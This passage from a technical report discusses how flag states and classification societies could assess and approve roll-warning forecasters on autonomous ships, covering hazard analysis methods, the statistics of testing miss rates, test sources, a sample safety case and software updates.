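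IMO also states that simulation-based testing should not replace full-scale testing. This is hard to apply to a roll warning. A crew can check in ordinary waves that the sensors, software and alarm work together. But dangerous swell may not occur during the trial, and a loaded ship deliberately steered into parametric roll could lose its cargo. A sensible reading is that full-scale trials should cover everything the crew can test safely, while simulations and model tests cover the rest. If a flag state refused to accept any simulated tests of dangerous conditions, few forecasters could win approval for automatic use.

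Under the Code's software principles, which apply throughout, software should have an explicit operational design domain and perform consistently in varied circumstances. Its developers should keep testing it while it is in use, and its methods and data sources should be open to audit. A manoeuvring model with a few dozen coefficients can meet these principles fairly easily. The developer of a neural network can document its training data and test results but would find it much harder to explain a single roll forecast. The Code leaves it to the flag state to decide how much explanation is enough.

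Systems should also store their data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. For a forecaster, the log should include every forecast, its inputs and the software version. An investigator could then tell whether a warning came late or the ship failed to act on it. At the 12 kilobits a second described earlier, track forecasts would take up about 4 gigabytes in 30 days. An owner could easily keep them for years, and would need to, because months may pass between dangerous episodes.

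### A hazard analysis of a late roll warning

For the risk assessment, IMO refers in a footnote to several methods, including systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which looks for unsafe interactions between parts of a system as well as broken parts. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives practical guidance on it. The analyst defines the losses to prevent, models who or what controls the ship, identifies unsafe control actions and works out how they could arise. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2019) includes commands that come too early, too late or out of order among these unsafe actions. A correct roll warning can therefore count as a hazard if it comes too late.

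The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) commissioned a related method specifically for MASS. Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues (2025) set out the method's 19 steps in *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description*. The analyst examines each function of the ship using guidewords such as "not provided", "too early/late" and "stops too soon".

In this example, the function is to warn of heavy rolling and the guideword is "too early/late". The loading data give the wrong GM, so the forecaster predicts parametric roll at the wrong encounter period. It gives no warning until the rolling itself shows up in the data, at 12 degrees. With the growth rate used in earlier examples, the roll reaches 20 degrees after another 39 seconds. A ship like the one in the Nomoto example could change its heading by only 17 degrees in that time.

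The analyst next identifies the conditions that make an accident possible, here a long swell, and rates how often the ship meets them. Exposure is low if the conditions are present for less than 1 per cent of the operating time, and medium if they occur on between 1 and 10 per cent of voyages. A swell could qualify as both. Suppose one half-hour in 1,000 is dangerous, which makes the exposure low by duration. If the dangerous half-hours come in storms that each contain five of them, and each voyage lasts ten days, about 10 per cent of voyages meet such a storm, and the exposure is medium by frequency. The choice matters because RBAT uses a different risk matrix for each exposure level.

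If nothing stops the rolling, the worst outcome might be a capsize with several deaths, which RBAT rates as catastrophic. The analyst then looks for protections that would still work after the late warning. A protection counts only if it does not depend on the part that failed or on a detection method that another protection already uses.

| Possible protection | Does it count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
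| The forecaster's own count of recent errors | Not as a separate protection | It belongs to the system that failed, and it is too slow |
| A roll alarm at 10 degrees, with its own sensor, that orders the rudder over | Doubtful | It detects the danger independently, but the ship can turn only 28 degrees before it rolls to 20 |
| A remote operator who responds to that alarm | No | The operator depends on the same detection and has even less time |
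| A check that compares the measured roll period with the encounter period | Yes, if tests show that it works | It does not use the loading data and can act before heavy rolling starts |

Effectiveness is rated "medium" if one protection works whatever the cause, and "high" if two do. If only the roll-period check qualifies, the designers might add another protection or keep the ship out of long swells.

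Kvinnesland and colleagues suggest comparing a scenario that still has a medium risk with the same failure on a crewed ship. If the two are equivalent, the risk may be acceptable. This test is weak for parametric roll because a forecaster that never gave a warning might pass it. The ZIM Kingston had a full crew and no useful warning.

By design, RBAT does not estimate how often software fails. According to DNV GL, experts who helped develop it concluded that probabilities are unsuitable for faults in design or programming. Such a fault is often present from the first day and stays hidden until particular circumstances reveal it. With the wrong GM, for example, the forecaster would fail in the same way every time the ship met that swell with that cargo.

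### What classification societies and standards add

Flag states often rely on classification societies for technical checks. If the flag state agrees, DNV acts as a third party and evaluates autonomous ships against its guideline DNV-CG-0264 (latest listed edition December 2024). The aim is for these ships to be at least as safe as conventional ones. DNV has also based a set of class notations, called AROS, on the guideline. A ship can earn these labels for its navigation, engineering, operational or safety functions, and they distinguish decision support from supervised and full autonomy. A roll forecaster could change category without any change to its code if the ship started acting on its warnings automatically.

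Rødseth and colleagues compared the 2021 approval guidelines of five classification societies and the Norwegian authorities. All six bodies asked for a description of the ship's functions, but only ClassNK clearly covered how the condition of the ship's systems affects those functions. For a forecasting system, this includes what it does when the wave radar fails. Lloyd's Register's code did not cover how people and automation share responsibility. In later work with Warwick, Lloyd's Register calls for rigorous assurance of complex software and autonomous decisions.

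The guidance on simulation models is probably the most useful for a physical forecaster, since a manoeuvring forecast is a simulation that runs on board. Under DNV's *Assurance of simulation models* (2021), the developer first decides how much confidence is needed in the model, based on the risks of using it. An assessor then checks whether the supplier is mature enough for that level, whether the model's concept and code are sound, and whether its results match reality. DNV ties the level of confidence to the risk that the model is "fooling the user", as a smooth predicted track would if it ended 70 metres from the ship's true position. The American Bureau of Shipping (ABS) gives similar guidance in its *Guidance Notes on Verification and Validation of Models, Simulations, and Digital Twins* (2024).

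For forecasting models trained on data, DNV's *Assurance of AI-enabled systems* (2023) provides a framework for building knowledge of how a system behaves. Hafver (2025), presenting it for DNV, recommends taking a systems approach to complexity, updating frequently for systems that change, and treating uncertainty explicitly where knowledge is missing. DNV's *Taking AI from hype to real value* describes a narrower recommended practice that aims to keep the risk of machine-learning applications acceptable.

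AMLAS, a method from the University of York, divides the development of a learned component into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developers write down an argument and the evidence for it. If a roll forecaster's training records contain only waves from the side, the developers should find this out at the data stage, before anyone relies on the forecaster in waves from ahead.

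IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, sets numerical failure targets. For a safety function that seldom has to act, the lowest integrity level requires fewer than one failure in ten demands, and the highest requires fewer than one in 10,000. The 2010 edition also advises against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at any level above the lowest. The failure targets apply to safety functions in general, so a designer still has to decide what counts as a failure of a forecast. For example, a warning 39 seconds before the limit may be early enough for a small boat but too late for a large ship.

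These documents help a developer organise the evidence, but none is specifically about forecasting a ship's response, so the developer and the flag state still have to agree on the forecast horizon, the accuracy and the number of tests.

### How many dangerous episodes?

If a forecaster misses a share p of dangerous episodes, the chance that it gets through n independent ones without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives an upper bound on the miss rate with 95 per cent confidence:

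p ≈ 3/n

If a forecaster goes 300 episodes without a miss, its miss rate is probably below 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 episodes without a miss, or about 47,000 with one miss.

The earlier example assumed that one half-hour in 1,000 is dangerous. A ship always at sea would have about 17 or 18 dangerous half-hours a year, but those in the same storm are not independent. If they come in groups of five, the ship has only about 3.5 independent episodes a year, and collecting 30,000 would take about 8,600 years. A fleet of 100 ships would need about 86 years.

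A second protection greatly reduces the number of episodes needed. If the target is less than one accident in 1,000 years and a ship meets 3.5 dangerous episodes a year, it may fail in at most one of every 3,500. Showing this for a forecaster working alone takes 10,500 episodes without a miss. If a separate check catches most of what the forecaster misses, it might be enough to show that the forecaster misses fewer than 1 in 100 and the check fewer than 1 in 35. The first takes 300 episodes and the second 105, and the same episodes can be used for both.

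This works only if the two fail independently. If a wrong GM causes both to fail in one episode out of 1,000, the ship will have an accident about every 290 years on average, however well each performs otherwise. The 3/n formula also applies only if the test episodes resemble those the ship will meet. Thirty thousand episodes with correct loading data provide almost no evidence of how well the forecaster works with incorrect data.

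False alarms are much easier to measure because most half-hours are safe. Three weeks at sea contain about 1,000 half-hours. If the true false-alarm rate is 5 per cent and the half-hours are independent, the measured rate will usually be within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate. A supplier could therefore report a reliable false-alarm rate after a month or two, long before it knew how many dangers the system misses.

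### Where the test episodes could come from

A model basin can produce dangerous waves on demand, as in the ZIM Kingston tests. Small models also roll faster than full-size ships, so at a scale of 1:60, three minutes of a ship's rolling take about 23 seconds. If the water needs ten minutes to settle between runs, 30,000 runs would require about 208 days of settling time around the clock, which would be expensive but feasible. The harder problem is that the basin staff know the model's weight, centre of gravity and waves precisely. Unless they give the forecaster wrong loading data and noisy wave measurements, the tests leave out the most likely causes of a miss.

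Simulation can cover many more loadings, headings and faults. At the speed of the SAMMON simulator, 30,000 ten-minute episodes would take about four hours on an ordinary computer. Detailed flow simulations are far slower, but faster models may leave out dangerous motions altogether. The roll-only program, for example, did not reproduce the rolling in which the Maersk Essen lost containers. A forecaster could score perfectly in such a program and still fail to predict that rolling.

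With so many runs, people cannot judge each one by eye. *Safety and COLREG evaluation for marine collision avoidance algorithms* (2023) argues that formal proofs are poorly suited to such complex systems, and presents a way to automatically score simulated encounters for safety and compliance with COLREG. A forecast that limits the planner's choices would need a similar score for the ship's rolling.

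Simulation can also help engineers decide how accurate a forecast has to be. *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* (Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues, 2025) uses a traffic simulator to study how collision avoidance depends on the quality of information about the surroundings. Engineers could do the same with response forecasts by adding larger and larger errors to the predicted track until the ships start passing too close. This would base the accuracy requirement on the decision the forecast supports, which seems better than choosing a correlation of, say, 0.9 because other studies report it.

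Silent running means installing the forecaster on a crewed ship and recording its predictions without letting anyone act on them. This tests it with real sensors, waves and loading-data errors, none of which a simulation fully reproduces. However, the crew's normal actions will prevent some forecasts from being checked. If an officer feels the ship start to roll and changes course, nobody learns whether the forecast of a 25-degree roll on the old heading was right. The records will contain many false alarms and ordinary rolls but few complete dangerous episodes. They also won't show whether an automatic turn would have helped.

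Owners could collect more episodes by sharing data. At 3.5 episodes per ship per year, 300 ships would need about 29 years to collect 30,000 episodes, but only a few months to collect 300. The ships would have to be fairly similar, since a forecaster that works on a ferry may fail on a container ship with a flared bow. Owners may also be reluctant to share records of near misses that could interest an insurer. If they contribute only the episodes that ended well, the measured miss rate will be too low.

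### A safety case for one forecaster

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The sketch below covers the invented cargo ship sailing with nobody on the bridge in waves of up to 3 metres. Its main claim is that heavy rolling will cause an accident less than once in 1,000 years. The forecaster uses the wave radar and the loading data, and a separate check uses only the measured roll and pitch.

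| Claim | Evidence | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The forecaster gives three minutes' warning in at least 99 of 100 dangerous episodes | 300 varied basin and simulated episodes without a miss, then silent running at sea | The test seas may differ from those on the route |
| The forecaster has the right natural roll period | Comparison of the loading data with the measured roll | In a regular swell, the ship may roll at the encounter period instead of its own |
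| The separate check misses fewer than 1 in 35 | The same episodes, with deliberate errors in the loading data | Both systems may fail in an unusual sea |
| The automatic turn reduces the rolling and avoids other ships | Simulations of many loadings and encounters, and full-scale turns in moderate waves | No single heading is safe in every sea |
| The ship runs the version that the engineers tested | Software records, logs and surveys | An update may change the forecasts in rare conditions |

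The three minutes in the first claim allow for the ship's slow response. A ship like the one in the Nomoto example needs about a minute and a half to turn 60 degrees, which leaves another minute and a half to check for traffic and choose a direction. In the earlier example, the roll grew from 2 degrees to 20 in about three minutes, so a warning that early has to come before the rolling is noticeable. It therefore depends on knowing the encounter period and the natural roll period.

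The system is therefore most vulnerable to an error in the natural roll period, which may cause the forecaster to miss the danger and the software to choose a bad heading for the escape. The separate check is meant to catch this error by measuring the period, but the period is hardest to measure in the long, regular swell that creates the danger. More episodes with correct data would not fix this problem. The owner would gain more by measuring the roll period soon after leaving port, in short, irregular waves where it is easier to identify, and keeping the bridge staffed until the measurement agreed with the loading data.

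The safety case would also be much easier to make for a forecaster that only advised an officer on the bridge. It would no longer need the claim about the automatic turn, and the officer would provide further protection. Instead, the owner would need evidence from trials in which officers receive some wrong forecasts and have to notice them.

### What happens after an update?

Surveyors may need to inspect the ship again after any software update that could affect the compatibility, security or stability of its systems. The owner should also re-evaluate the ConOps after software changes. A retrained roll forecaster could easily pass a compatibility check, because its inputs and type of output are the same, yet forecast less accurately in the sea conditions that matter most. The flag state would have to treat retraining as a change to the evidence for relying on the forecaster, as well as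 a change to the software.

DNV warns that if a system keeps learning while in use, each new data point could invalidate a conventional certificate, which normally lasts three to five years. A developer can avoid this by freezing the network and retraining it ashore at intervals. The frozen network still becomes outdated as the ship carries different cargoes and sails new routes, which is one reason DNV wants continued monitoring and regular updates to the evidence.

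A developer who updates a forecaster does not have to gather all the evidence again. Suppose the developer has an archive of 3,000 difficult episodes, and the old and new versions differ on whether to warn in 60 of them. Engineers can examine all 60. They can then run the new version silently alongside the old one for a few months before switching over, and keep the old version ready in case they need it. The developer should keep part of the archive out of both training and routine testing, because a forecaster repeatedly tuned to the same 3,000 episodes may perform well on those and poorly on others.

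Some forecasting models re-estimate their coefficients continually during the voyage, so nobody can approve each new value. A flag state could instead approve the updating method and limits on how far and how fast each coefficient may move. If a coefficient reached a limit, the ship would return to the last approved values and stop using the forecast for automatic action.

### Goals or numbers?

IMO's goal-based approach suits ships of very different sizes and leaves room for new forecasting methods. Numerical requirements can also encourage the wrong design. For example, a supplier could meet a coverage requirement simply by widening the prediction intervals.

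The argument for common numerical requirements is that flag states will otherwise set their own, which can lead to different levels of safety, according to DNV GL. An owner whose forecaster failed one country's requirements could register the ship in another. Buyers also have trouble comparing products when one supplier reports a correlation over 30 seconds and another reports an error in degrees.

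Numerical rules can allow for differences in ship size. IMO's manoeuvrability standards, for example, limit the width of a hard turn to five ship lengths rather than a fixed number of metres. A rule on roll warnings could likewise require them to come early enough for the ship to turn 60 degrees, based on the time measured in its own sea trials.

There is less basis for choosing a miss rate, since nobody has counted enough dangerous episodes to know what a good forecaster can achieve. It would make sense to standardise the measurements before setting a pass mark. Every supplier could report warning time, misses and false alarms on a common set of episodes, including some with wrong loading data and a failed wave radar. Flag states could require these reports under the voluntary Code, and the results would give IMO evidence to use when it writes the mandatory one.
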